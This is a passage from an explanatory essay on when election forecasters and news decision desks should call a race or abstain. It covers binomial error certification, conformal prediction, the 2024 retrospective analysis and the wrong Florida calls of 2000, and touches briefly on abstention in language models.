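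Schilling suggests that many undecided voters, and some supporters of the third-party candidate Ralph Nader, may have moved to Gore at the last minute. He also notes that Voter.com polled online and that its results differed from other polls' results throughout the campaign. Larger samples would not have corrected either problem. A forecaster who combined the polls and also allowed for a shared error of about 1.3 points in the lead, a third of what FiveThirtyEight assumed in 2016, would have abstained at the 2.5% limit.

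## Setting the limit from past forecasts and outcomes

Most of the error in the polls of 2000 did not come from sampling, so a forecaster could not have predicted it from sampling theory. She can measure such errors by applying her rule to past races and counting the wrong calls. The count includes errors from every source, from nonresponse to late changes of mind. It doesn't depend on the model being right, since a bad model produces more wrong calls. But she must test the rule on races she did not use to build it. A model fitted to the elections of 2008 to 2020 will look accurate on those elections even if it is useless for the next one.

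### How many past calls it takes

A perfect record doesn't prove that a rule is accurate, because a poor rule can be lucky for a while. If each call independently has a chance b of being wrong, the chance that n calls are all right is (1 − b)^n. To be 95% confident, the forecaster finds the value of b at which her record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. For 20 correct calls,

(1 − b)^20 = 0.05, so b = 13.9%.

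A forecaster who has called 20 presidential elections correctly can certify only that at most about 14% of her calls are wrong. If one of the 20 calls had been wrong, that limit would be 21.6%.

For k wrong calls out of n, she solves

sum of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j), over j from 0 to k, = 0.05.

The left side is the chance of k or fewer wrong calls. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that no tighter bound is possible in this setting. The table shows how many past calls she needs at 95% confidence.

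| Limit on error among calls | No wrong calls | One wrong call | Two wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |

The limit and the confidence level are separate choices. A forecaster who certifies a limit of 0.5% at 95% confidence wants at most one call in 200 to be wrong and accepts a 5% chance of certifying a rule that is wrong more often.

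Only calls count towards these numbers, so if she abstains in half of all races, she needs twice as many past races. Presidential elections alone would take 236 years to supply 59 calls, even if she never abstained. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) reach a similar conclusion about probability forecasts in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes them as saying that society "simply lacks sufficient data to evaluate forecasts empirically". There are far more state and congressional races, but errors in calling them are not independent.

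### Choosing a threshold from the same record

So far the forecaster has tested a single rule. Usually she also wants to use the record to choose the loosest threshold that keeps the error among calls within her limit. If she tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest that passes, her 95% confidence no longer holds. Suppose she tries 20 thresholds that are all slightly too loose, each with up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If she tested each on separate data, the chance that at least one passes would be up to about 64%. Thresholds tested on the same data tend to pass or fail together, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

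The simplest remedy is again to divide the 5%, this time by the number of thresholds (the Bonferroni correction). With 20 thresholds, each test gets 0.25%, and certifying a 0.5% error rate takes 1,196 calls without an error instead of 598.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used a version of this correction to make image classifiers abstain. Their algorithm sorts the labelled images by the network's confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the bound on the error rate among calls is below the target, it tries a looser threshold next. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the range, so 5,000 images need only 13 steps, and each step gets a thirteenth of the allowance. On a standard set of small photographs, the network was right 93.5% of the time when it always answered. With a target of 1% error at 99.9% confidence, it answered 78.6% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

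The proof applies to fixed thresholds, but the search chooses each threshold using earlier results. Dividing the 5% allowance by 13 is therefore not quite enough, because the search could have ended at any of thousands of thresholds. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by having the user list the thresholds before looking at the data. It also describes a way to test them in order without dividing the allowance. The forecaster starts with the threshold she expects to be safest, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure.

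She can certify a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold on her list passes its test. That happens with at most a 5% chance, so her chance of certifying any threshold that is too loose is also at most 5%.

Suppose she has 600 past races and wants at most 5% of her calls to be wrong. She plans to test four thresholds for the favourite's probability, from strictest to loosest.

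| Favourite's probability at least | Past calls | Wrong calls | Observed error | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 300 | 7 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| 80% | 500 | 40 | 8.0% | over 99% |

The first two thresholds pass because the chance in the last column is below 5%. The third fails despite an observed error of only 3.5%, so she stops there. She can use the 95% threshold, with which she would have called half of the past races. With the Bonferroni correction, the chance would have had to be below 1.25% for a threshold to pass, and only the 99% threshold would have passed.

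The order in which she tests the thresholds matters. A threshold needs at least 59 calls to pass, even if every call is correct. If she had started with one so strict that it produced only 40 calls, it would have failed, and the procedure would have stopped with nothing certified. For a similar reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted cases from their experiment.

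### Conformal prediction

A second way to use past cases, called conformal prediction, tests each candidate separately by measuring how unusual a win for that candidate would be compared with past winners. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed the method, which works with any model, even a poor one.

Suppose a forecaster has 19 past races that she didn't use to build her model, and the model gave the eventual winners these chances, in per cent:

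9, 28, 45, 55, 61, 66, 70, 74, 78, 81, 84, 86, 88, 90, 92, 94, 96, 97, 99.

In the new race, the favourite has an 89% chance and the underdog 11%. She then takes these steps:

1. She supposes that the underdog wins and adds 11% to the list, which now has 20 entries.
2. She counts the entries that are at or below 11%. There are two, the 9% and the new one, so the underdog's p-value is 2/20, or 10%.
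3. She does the same for the favourite. Fourteen entries are at or below 89%, so the p-value is 70%.
4. She keeps every candidate whose p-value is above her error level.

At an error level of 10%, she drops the underdog and calls the race. If the underdog had a 30% chance instead, the p-value would be 3/20, or 15%, and she would abstain.

The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the past cases and the new one doesn't change their joint probability. The new winner's entry is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20. She drops the winner only if that entry is one of the two lowest, which has a 2/20 chance. The argument depends only on the order of the model's probabilities. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) shows that mixing several distributions under which cases are independent usually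 gives one under which they are exchangeable but not independent.

With 19 past races, no p-value can be below 1/20, so the forecaster can't rule out any candidate at an error level below 5%. She needs 199 races for a level of 0.5%. That is far fewer than the 598 calls in the earlier table, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the sets of past races she might have had, and every abstention counts as a correct prediction.

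### When the list has one name

In the example, the forecaster drops any candidate with less than a 28% chance. She would call a race at 73 to 27, and if the model's probabilities were right, that call would have a 27% chance of being wrong. Her 10% limit can still hold because it applies to all races, including those in which she abstains and can't be wrong.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the error rate for single-name lists when there are two possible outcomes. Empty lists are always wrong, and the remaining errors must all come from lists with one name:

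error among single-name lists = (α − share of empty lists) / share of single-name lists.

This is the earlier identity between overall error and error among calls, with an allowance for empty lists. It holds exactly if the method breaks ties at random. At a 10% error level with no empty lists, a forecaster who calls 40% of races is wrong in 25% of her calls. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the extreme case, in which 90% of lists contain both answers and the other 10% contain only the wrong one. Every call is then wrong, even though the overall error rate is exactly 10%, as the method allows.

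The list is empty when neither outcome resembles the past winners. At an error level of 30%, the forecaster in the example would drop anyone below 66%, so the list would be empty in a close race. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty list as an abstention due to novelty, and a list with both names as an abstention due to ambiguity.

The forecaster can apply the formula before she knows any results. If she forecasts 200 races at a 5% level, she should expect ten errors. If two lists are empty and 80 have one name, about eight of those 80 calls will be wrong, or 10%. If that rate is too high, she still has time to tighten her threshold, although the rate is only an estimate and becomes unreliable when there are many empty lists and few calls.

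*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a way to produce single-name lists more often while keeping the usual limit on overall error. In a two-candidate race, this can also lower the error rate among those lists. If the overall error rate stays at 10% and the share of single-name lists rises from 40% to 80%, the error rate among them falls from 25% to 12.5%. But the forecaster learns the share only after choosing the method, so she still can't promise in advance a limit on the error rate among her calls.

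As with crowded races, a good average can hide groups with high error rates. Mehrtens and colleagues tested conformal prediction on images of seven skin conditions. It met its overall target, but its lists of possible diagnoses included the right answer too often for ordinary moles and too seldom for every other condition, including melanoma. Calibrating each group separately solves this if each group has enough past cases, but it still doesn't guarantee the error rate for each individual case. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* cites proofs that, for continuous data, a method could give that guarantee for every possible distribution only by giving infinitely wide ranges almost everywhere.

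### Limiting error among the selected cases

Researchers have since worked on guarantees that apply only to the cases a forecaster selects. Selection destroys exchangeability. If she publishes only when the favourite is far ahead, the new race is no longer comparable with all her past races. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) describes the usual solution of comparing the new case only with past cases that the same selection rule would have picked. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that the error rate among selected cases is then at most α, provided the selection rule does not depend on the order of the cases.

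In the example with 19 races, suppose the forecaster decides to publish only when the favourite has at least an 80% chance. Eleven past races qualify. The favourite won ten of them, with a chance of at least 81% each time, and lost the other to a candidate with a 9% chance. The underdog with an 11% chance now has a p-value of 2/12, or about 17%, instead of 10%, because the one upset is counted among 11 races that looked safe rather than 19 races of all kinds. The forecaster therefore keeps the underdog on the list and abstains.

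Her list for a selected race can still contain both names. If she then ignores the lists with two names, she has selected a second time and loses the guarantee. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) handles both steps together, using one threshold to accept cases and another to set the length of the lists. It aims to make the lists as short as possible while meeting a required acceptance rate and a limit on the error among accepted cases. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) also chooses which lists to report and controls the share of reported lists that miss the right answer.

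The error rate among calls is harder to limit because its denominator, the number of calls, also depends on chance. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) objects that the two-threshold method avoids this problem by using a cutoff that depends on the whole population, which a forecaster doesn't know. For two-candidate races, the ordered testing in *Learn then Test* is simpler and seems the better choice. It limits the error rate among calls directly, and its binomial calculation uses the actual number of calls.

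### The 2024 election, predicted afterwards

*Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to Donald Trump's victory over Kamala Harris. This retrospective study is dated a year after the election, but it uses only polls available a week before the vote and a type of model that some of its authors had published in 2023.

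The model uses small-area estimation, which improves estimates for places with little data by using information from other places. It used the 2016 and 2020 elections to estimate how far the polls in each state had understated each candidate, then corrected the 2024 polls by the same amounts. It predicted the right winner in all 44 states that had polls after Harris became the Democratic candidate. A simple average of the polls was wrong in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

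The 44 correct calls are less impressive than they sound. Most states were not close, so the simple average was right in 41 of them. The other three calls depended on largely the same correction, which moves the margin in an even race about four points towards the Republican. The correction worked because the polls missed in the same direction for a third time. Kennedy and colleagues had found that the direction is close to a coin flip from one election to the next, and if the polls had understated Harris instead, the correction would have made the forecast worse. Even if the 44 results were independent, we could conclude from a perfect record only that the error rate was below 6.6%, at 95% confidence.

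Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know how sure the model should have been, so they defined the probability of incorrect prediction as the chance that the model names the wrong winner, given who really won. In a state that Trump won, this is the chance that the predicted margin favours Harris. A forecaster deciding whether to make a call instead needs the chance that the call is wrong given the polls, but both chances should be high in close states.

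They first estimated it with the bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates data from the fitted model and measures how much the predictions vary. The result for Michigan and Pennsylvania was implausibly low, below one in 100,000. The bootstrap accounted for random variation in the polls but not for the possibility that the model was wrong. The conformal method gave much larger figures.

| State | Bootstrap | Conformal | Conformal, after allowing for pollster bias |
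|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | under 0.01% | 49.4% | 35–48% |
| Michigan | under 0.01% | 49.4% | 38–49% |
| Nevada | 3.8% | 49.4% | 35–48% |
| Wisconsin | under 0.01% | 33.5% | 26–39% |
| Kansas | under 0.01% | 48.3% | 22–35% |
| Florida | under 0.01% | 4.7% | 8–16% |
| New Hampshire | under 0.01% | 2.9% | 23–32% |
| New York | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 18–31% |

A forecaster who made a call whenever the conformal figure was at most 5% would have called 25 of the 44 states, all correctly, and none of the seven battlegrounds. With the same limit on the bootstrap figures, she would have called every state but Maine, also correctly. One election can't show that using the conformal figures was wiser, though the bootstrap's figure of one in 100,000 is hard to defend.

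The conformal figures have problems too. Zheng and colleagues estimated them by fitting the model to 2020 and comparing it with 2016, using only states of the same political leaning. They chose 2016 because it resembled 2024. Part of the resemblance was that, "in hindsight", the media and polls had been too confident of a Democratic victory both times, which a forecaster could not have known about 2024 before the election. Swapping 2016 and 2020 gave similar results, however, so the choice may not have mattered much.

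A more serious problem is that the paper treats every 2016 poll as a copy of its state's result, because there were too few comparable states. Its calculation therefore measures how far the polls were from the model's prediction, but a forecaster needs to know how far the results were from it. The paper's theorem applies to the true level of support among the voters each pollster could reach, which nobody observes. Six of the seven battlegrounds also received the same 49.4%, although the predicted leads ranged from about one point to nearly five.

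To see how much pollster bias mattered, Zheng and colleagues subtracted random biases from the 2016 polls 200 times, drawing them from the range of errors in similar states. The last column of the table gives the middle 90% of the results. In New York, which Harris won by more than 12 points, the chance of a wrong call rose from near zero to about one in four. In battleground states, the chance mostly fell but remained far too high for a call. Zheng and colleagues concluded from the drop that the original method had overstated the uncertainty in those states. A forecaster who required the whole range to be at or below 5% would have called only ten states.

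### When the past is a poor guide

All these methods require past cases to be comparable with the new one. The binomial bound also requires the calls to be independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability and does not hold when errors are shared across states.

When errors cluster in a few elections, the number of elections in a forecaster's record matters much more than the number of calls. The earlier forecaster's methods fail in one election out of 20. If a fifth of her calls are wrong in those elections, her long-run error rate is 1%. If the errors were independent, she would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting 598 calls right in a row. But at 50 calls per election, 598 calls take 12 elections, and there is a 54% chance that her methods fail in none of them. She would then certify an error rate of 0.5%, half the true rate.

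Shared errors affect forecasts in the same way. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018), which models political support as if it spread like a disease, found that correlating the results of demographically similar states made its forecast probability of a Trump win in 2016 about four times as high. An early version that mistakenly used the wrong states' demographics gave similar results. This suggests that allowing for a shared error matters more than getting its exact pattern right.

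Elections and polling methods also change over time. If pollsters correct for having too many college graduates in their samples, a problem in 2016, their errors from that year no longer represent the errors in their new polls. Mehrtens and colleagues found that conformal prediction missed its target when they used tissue images from new clinics or changed the proportion of images with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics fixed the problem caused by the change of clinic. An election forecaster can't recalibrate this way, because the results she would need arrive only after the election.

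She can give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) does this for county results in the 2020 presidential election, on the hypothesis that counties with similar demographics in 2016 would behave similarly in 2020. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) weights old surveys to predict present outcomes, but its guarantee is approximate and requires large samples and several assumptions. Weighting helps with differences that the forecaster can identify and measure, but it can't allow for a kind of polling error that has never happened. She has to judge how likely such an error is, as she does when choosing a set of models.

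### Misleading cases and language models

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, drop the assumption of exchangeability for much of the data. An algorithm has to label a series of cases one at a time. Some are random draws from a fixed distribution, but an adversary chooses the others, which may be the majority, to cause mistakes. The algorithm may abstain, and is not penalized for abstaining on the adversary's cases. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm could do well if it knew the distribution of the random cases. Yu and Blanchard show that this knowledge isn't necessary if the adversary fixes its cases in advance.

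There is a trade-off between wrong predictions and needless abstentions on ordinary cases. Over T cases, one method can keep the number of each to roughly T^(3/4), ignoring factors that depend on the problem's complexity. That is about 10% of 10,000 cases and 1% of 100 million, so it takes many cases for the guarantee to become useful. For some problems, provably no method can do very well at both. Over 10,000 cases, an adversary can force any algorithm to have an expected total of at least three wrong predictions or at least 50 needless abstentions. It is not known whether similar guarantees are possible for all learnable problems when the adversary can react to the algorithm.

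The result doesn't transfer easily to elections. Yu and Blanchard assume that a fixed rule of a known type determines the right answer in every case, including the adversary's cases, so the only uncertainty is which rule it is. An election's outcome can be uncertain even to someone who knows everything about how the polls work.

Limits are easier to set for language models, because developers can collect thousands of questions with known answers. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, while a language model is still working on a problem, how likely its final answer is to be right. The model stops and abstains if the estimate falls too low. On a set of olympiad problems, the small model Qwen2.5 was right 43% of the time when it always answered. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 91% of the rest, compared with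 75% for the best alternative method. But it then solved only about 9% of all the problems, down from 43%.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Accuracy differed only modestly between models, but abstaining when confidence was low substantially reduced the error rate among the questions answered. They did not certify a limit on that error rate. A developer could certify one by testing confidence thresholds in order on a separate set of questions. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% at a single threshold, with 95% confidence, would take 59 correct answers in a row. The limit would hold only for users whose questions resemble the test questions.

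## Calling a winner while votes are being counted

Once the polls close, officials publish results through the night, and forecasters can use these counts as well as surveys. News organisations employ decision desks, teams of statisticians and political analysts, to judge when the uncounted ballots can no longer plausibly change who wins. *How the Decision Desk Works* (Trussler, 2023) describes the aim of NBC's desk as calling every race as early as possible without ever calling one wrongly. These goals conflict, so a desk needs a rule for when to stop waiting and call the race.

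### From poll closing to the last ballots

A desk can make its first calls as soon as the polls close. By then it has exit polls, in which interviewers ask people leaving a sample of polling places how they voted, and telephone surveys of people who voted early or by mail. Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International's *Evaluation of Edison/Mitofsky Election System 2004* (2005) describes the system that the American networks shared with the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, in 2004. The system covered 120 races and produced calls in 74 of them at poll closing. In close races, the desks waited until officials had counted a significant number of votes.

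The desk next receives results from sample precincts, which are small voting districts it picked in advance and where it arranged for people to phone in the results. In precincts where it also ran exit polls, it can compare the interviews with the votes. Joe Lenski of Edison told Pew Research Center (2016) that this comparison shows how far the exit polls have overstated or understated each candidate's support, and that his firm may then reweight them. The comparison can be badly misleading when it covers only a few precincts.

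County results let the desk estimate the vote in places that have reported nothing. Trussler invents a state of 15 counties in which the Democrat will win 58.2% of the vote. In the first results, from five counties, she has only 27.8%, because nearly half of those votes come from one heavily Republican county. So the desk ignores the total and compares each of the five counties with its own result at the previous election. On average the Democrat has gained 2.4 points, and the desk assumes that she will gain as much in the other ten. (Trussler's code subtracts the 2.4 points where it should add them, which helps to explain why its first estimates are a little low.)

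The desk also has to estimate how many people voted in each county. Trussler starts by guessing 95% of the previous turnout. By the twelfth update, four counties have finished counting and their turnout averages 79% of the previous level, so the model applies that figure to the remaining counties.

This model fails if suburbs and rural areas shift differently, so NBC groups similar counties and estimates a separate shift for each group. It also fails if the first votes a county reports differ from its later ones. Since 2020, Republicans have been much more likely to vote in person and Democrats to vote early or by mail, and a county may release all its mail ballots first. A desk can treat a county's mail and in-person votes as if they came from two counties. Trussler warns that the data needed for this are full of errors, and that the models NBC built for it worked in perhaps three states.

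The usual formula for sampling error doesn't work here because votes don't arrive in random order. NBC's desk therefore runs its model on past elections and records how far off the estimate was at each stage of the night. In Trussler's simulated version, the typical error falls from 1.6 points after the first of 18 updates to 1.0 after the eighth and 0.3 after the seventeenth. For 99.5% confidence, the estimate must differ from a tie by about 2.6 times the typical error, or 4.2 points at first, 2.6 after the eighth update and 0.9 near the end. Real elections would require larger margins because they fit the model's assumptions less closely than simulated ones.

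The live model that John Cherian, Lenny Bronner and Emmanuel Candès built for The Washington Post uses that night's results from places that have finished counting, along with their demographics and past votes, to predict a low and a high figure for each party's vote elsewhere. It then applies conformal prediction, checking those ranges against finished places that it left out of the fit. If it left out 19 counties, for example, it would measure how far each result fell outside its range, counting results inside the range as negative, and widen every range by the second-largest of these values. If the counties are exchangeable, the result in one more county has at least a 90% chance of falling inside its widened range.

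Exchangeability is doubtful on election night because small rural counties often finish counting before big cities. To call a state, a decision desk also needs a range for the statewide result, and it can't get one by adding up county estimates as if their errors were independent.

### The share a trailing candidate needs

Late in the count, a simpler calculation becomes more useful. Suppose the leader is ahead by L votes, R ballots for the two candidates remain, and the trailing candidate wins a share s of them. He gains sR votes and the leader gains (1 − s)R, so the lead shrinks by (2s − 1)R. To overtake the leader he needs

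(2s − 1)R > L, which is the same as s > (1 + L/R)/2.

If the trailing candidate is 10,000 votes behind with 40,000 left to count, he needs more than 62.5% of them. With 15,000 left he needs more than 83%, and with 10,000 or fewer he can't overtake the leader.

The desk can read the lead, L, off the count, but it has to estimate R, the number of ballots left to count. Officials may not know how many mail ballots are still in the post, and some voters cast provisional ballots, which count only after officials confirm that the voter was eligible. The desk also has to judge what share of the remaining ballots the trailing candidate is likely to win. If he needs 62.5% of them and has taken 45% of the mail ballots so far in the same counties, he seems unlikely to catch up. If the remaining ballots come from the city where he is strongest, he might.

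### How sure the desks want to be

NBC News requires at least 99.5% confidence before it projects a winner, and it makes no projection in a state until all polls there have closed. The AP gives no number for its test, but declares a winner when it concludes that the trailing candidate has no path to victory. An AP editor told journalists in 2020, "We don't make projections at the Associated Press" (Generocity, 2020).

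The two standards are more alike than their wording suggests. The AP also names winners in lopsided states as soon as the polls close, when officials have counted few or no votes and the other candidate could still win arithmetically. It must therefore disregard paths to victory that are sufficiently improbable, which is Cournot's principle without a stated threshold. NBC's standard has the advantage that it can be checked against a long enough record, though its 99.5% is only as reliable as the model that produces it.

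The AP also generally withholds its call when the margin is below 0.5 percentage points, because many states require or allow a recount at around that margin. In a state with five million votes, 0.5 points is 25,000 votes. Statewide recounts seldom change the margin by nearly that much, so the rule is very cautious as an allowance for recounts. It is easier to justify as protection against mistakes in the first count.

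Election desks use two labels when they withhold a call. NBC says a race is "too early to call" if one candidate may have a sizeable lead but the desk hasn't met its standard for a call, or if it has too little data to know the margin. It says "too close to call" only when it is statistically confident that the final margin will be under five points. The AP uses "too close to call" only after officials have counted nearly everything except provisional and late-arriving ballots and there is still no clear winner. In both systems, viewers should expect more votes to settle a "too early" race soon, but they may not settle one that is "too close". NBC also uses "apparent winner" for a projected winner whose lead is small enough that a recount could matter.

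The day after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, *Senate And House Races Still Uncalled After 2026 Midterms* (Williams, 2026) counted more than 60 House races and two Senate races without a call, although Democrats had already won control of both chambers. A desk can call control of the House while abstaining in dozens of individual races if the majority party would still have at least 218 of the 435 seats after losing all of them. A week after the vote, Associated Press' *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (2026) reported that Democrats were on track for 54 Senate seats and could win one or two more.

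Williams described the two open Senate races as "too close to call" the day after the election, while the AP still used "too early" six days later. The difference matters to readers who want to know whether to expect an answer that week. Waiting is also politically risky. CBS News' *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026) reported beforehand that experts expected some politicians to claim the elections were rigged, and explained why some calls would take time.

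### Florida in 2000: the call for Gore

The most damaging wrong calls in American television history came on 7 and 8 November 2000, when the presidency depended on Florida. ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News, NBC and the AP jointly owned the Voter News Service (VNS), which ran the exit polls, collected votes and calculated projections. Each owner then made its own calls from the same data.

In *How They Blew It*, Shepard (2001) reconstructed the 2000 election night in Florida from interviews with people at the decision desks. At 7:50 p.m. Eastern time, Voter News Service (VNS) estimated that Al Gore led George W. Bush by 5.4 points. A call required a "critical value" of 2.6, and Gore's was 3.2. NBC called the state for him at 7:49, CBS at 7:50, Fox at 7:52, the AP at 7:53 and CNN at 7:55. People in the Panhandle, which is in another time zone, could vote until 8:00. VNS had 237,115 counted votes, about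 4% of the six million that analysts expected.

Christopher Achen, a political scientist working for ABC, advised against calling Florida for Gore. He had spent four days studying why the VNS models had picked the wrong winner in the 1996 Senate race in New Hampshire, and had devised a rule of thumb to prevent a repeat. His rule indicated that it was too early to call Florida. The VNS model put Gore's chance of winning above 99%, while Achen put it nearer 85%. Two other ABC analysts also wanted to wait, but ABC called the state for Gore at 8:02. Gore's lead began to shrink within ten minutes, and by 10:16 VNS and nearly all its owners had withdrawn the call.

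### What the 3.2 left out

Shepard explains the critical value only as a degree of statistical certainty. Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International, whose system replaced VNS, define it exactly as the estimated lead divided by the standard error of that lead. A ratio of 2.6 corresponds to a 99.5% probability that the leader is the winner. They add that this calculation accounts only for sampling error. Their definition is for the 2004 system, but it fits what VNS did. Konner, who served on CNN's review panel, reports in *The Case for Caution* that those responsible for the 2000 projections assumed a one-in-200 risk of error, based essentially on sampling error.

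By that definition, Gore's lead of 5.4 points and VNS's ratio of 3.2 imply a standard error of 5.4/3.2, or about 1.7 points. Achen's 85% chance of a Gore win implies a lead of only 1.04 standard errors, so the standard error would be 5.4/1.04, or about 5.2 points.

| | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors | Chance that Gore was behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| As VNS calculated it | 1.7 points | 3.2 | 0.07% |
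| As Achen's 85% implies | 5.2 points | 1.04 | 15% |

If VNS understated its standard error about threefold, that alone would explain the difference. An estimate that favoured Gore by about 3.7 points would also produce Achen's 85%, even with the standard error left at 1.7 points. Achen had some reason to suspect a bias towards Gore, since exit polls tend to overstate the Democratic vote and Gore's exit-poll numbers were higher than VNS had predicted.

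Florida turned out to be a virtual tie, so the estimate was off by the whole 5.4 points. An error that large in Gore's favour should happen about once in 1,500 races on VNS's figures, and about once in seven on Achen's. According to NYU Stern, Warren Mitofsky, who invented the exit poll and ran a desk that CBS and CNN shared, later attributed the call for Gore to the ordinary statistical error in any projection. But Paul Biemer, a statistician at the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), which VNS hired to review its methods, testified in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001) that the screens understated the true error, so the risk of a wrong call could be substantially higher than analysts thought. RTI's account is more convincing, because it doesn't require a one-in-1,500 accident in the state that decided the election.

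Understating the standard error threefold does the most harm when a lead only just meets the threshold for a call. A lead that VNS measured as 2.6 standard errors would really be about 0.87 standard errors, and a call based on it would have a 19% chance of being wrong instead of 0.5%. To be 99.5% sure of the winner from the Florida data, a decision desk would have needed an estimated lead of about 13.5 points.

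None of this had shown up in the desks' record. Murray Edelman, the editorial director of VNS, noted that desks had used such models in about 2,000 races with six errors, or 0.3%. Most of those races were not close, and a model that understates its error threefold can still call a 20-point race correctly. Even if the races had been independent, six errors in 2,000 would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate was below 0.6%, not that it was as low as the 0.5% the desks believed they had.

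### Where the error came from

Exit polls at polling places miss people who vote by absentee ballot. Konner reports that VNS expected absentee ballots to make up 7.5% of Florida's votes, but they made up 12%. VNS also expected the absentee vote to be 15.3 points more Republican than the Election Day vote, but it was 23.7 points more Republican. If those figures refer to the lead, VNS should have subtracted 12% × 23.7, or 2.8 points, from Gore's Election Day lead, but it subtracted only 7.5% × 15.3, or 1.1 points, an error of 1.7 points. If they refer to the Republican share, the error is twice as large, 3.4 points. Either way, absentee ballots explain a good part of the 5.4 points, but not all.

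The choice of past election also mattered. VNS projected the state's result by comparing its sample precincts with one earlier race, and its model selected the 1998 election for governor. VNS's director, Ted Savaglio, told the House committee that a comparison with the 1996 presidential election would have prevented the call. Crane and Martin's rule for several models would require a clear lead under every defensible comparison, so a desk following it could have run both comparisons and abstained.

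Accounts differ on whether the exit polls were biased. Shepard, writing within weeks of the election, reported that experts had found no bias, but later evidence suggests there was some. Edelman's internal report, as CNN described it, found that the Tampa exit poll inflated Gore's lead by 16 points at the time of the call, and RTI listed bias in the exit-poll estimates among the main sources of error. Votes from the sample precincts should have corrected this, but Mitofsky had them from only 12 of the 120, and those votes suggested that the exit polls were too favourable to Bush. RTI concluded that too few precincts had both exit polls and votes for this check to be reliable.

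Edelman wrote that VNS might not have made the call if any one of four errors had been absent, and that desks were making calls "at the minimum acceptable tolerances for risk". A rule that allows only for sampling error will eventually be applied when several other errors point in the same direction.

Viewers could not see any of this because the networks shared a data source. Five networks announced the same winner within 13 minutes. *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls* concludes that the networks largely failed to acknowledge that they all relied on VNS, which gave the impression that they had reached the same answer through independent research. When the networks began pooling their exit polls, the journalism professor Philip Meyer had warned that no other exit polls would exist to contradict a mistake by the pool.

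Competition added to the pressure to call a winner early. Tom Johnson, then head of CNN's news group, told Konner's panel that it was more important to be right but that on election night "there is a raw competitive race to be first". A network that waits after its rivals have named a winner may lose viewers, whereas if it joins them and the call proves wrong, they all share the embarrassment. By Chow's rule, a desk with a 99.5% standard treats a wrong call as 200 times as bad as waiting. If ABC's desk had accepted Achen's 85%, calling the state would have made sense only if a wrong call were less than about seven times as bad as waiting.

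### The call for Bush

By the early hours of 8 November, it was clear that whoever won Florida would be president. At 2:10 a.m. VNS had Bush ahead by 51,433 votes, with 179,713 still to count. Fox called the state and the presidency for him at 2:16, CBS and NBC at 2:17, CNN at 2:18 and ABC at 2:20. John Ellis, the analyst who recommended Fox's call, was Bush's first cousin. Meyer's *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call* quotes Mitofsky's reasoning: "You can't make up 50,000 out of 180,000." By the formula, Gore needed just over 64% of the remaining votes, slightly more than Shepard's figure of 63%.

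VNS had the wrong figures for both Bush's lead and the number of votes outstanding. In one precinct in Volusia County, a faulty memory card had given Gore minus 16,022 votes and Bush 2,813. The correct totals were 193 for Gore and 22 for Bush, so the card inflated Bush's lead by about 19,000. The county had traced the problem by 1:24 a.m., but VNS entered the bad total at 2:08. In Brevard County, an operator had typed in 4,000 too few votes for Gore. Without these errors, Bush's lead at 2:10 would have been about 28,000, close to the 30,513 in the AP's own count at 2:16. VNS had also badly underestimated the number of votes outstanding, which was nearer 360,000.

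| Bush's lead | Votes outstanding | Share Gore needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 180,000 | 64% |
| 30,000 | 180,000 | 58% |
| 50,000 | 360,000 | 57% |
| 30,000 | 360,000 | 54% |

The error in the estimate of outstanding votes changed the share Gore needed slightly more than the famous faulty memory card did. Mitofsky said afterwards that he would never have made the projection if he had known that 360,000 votes were still outstanding.

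Even 64% was less far-fetched than it seemed at the desks. Many of the late votes came from Broward and Palm Beach counties, where Gore won about 69% and 64% of the votes cast for the two main candidates. The VNS model projected that these areas would cut Bush's lead by about 30,000 votes. Meyer points out that the model would have projected a tie if it had started from the right figure.

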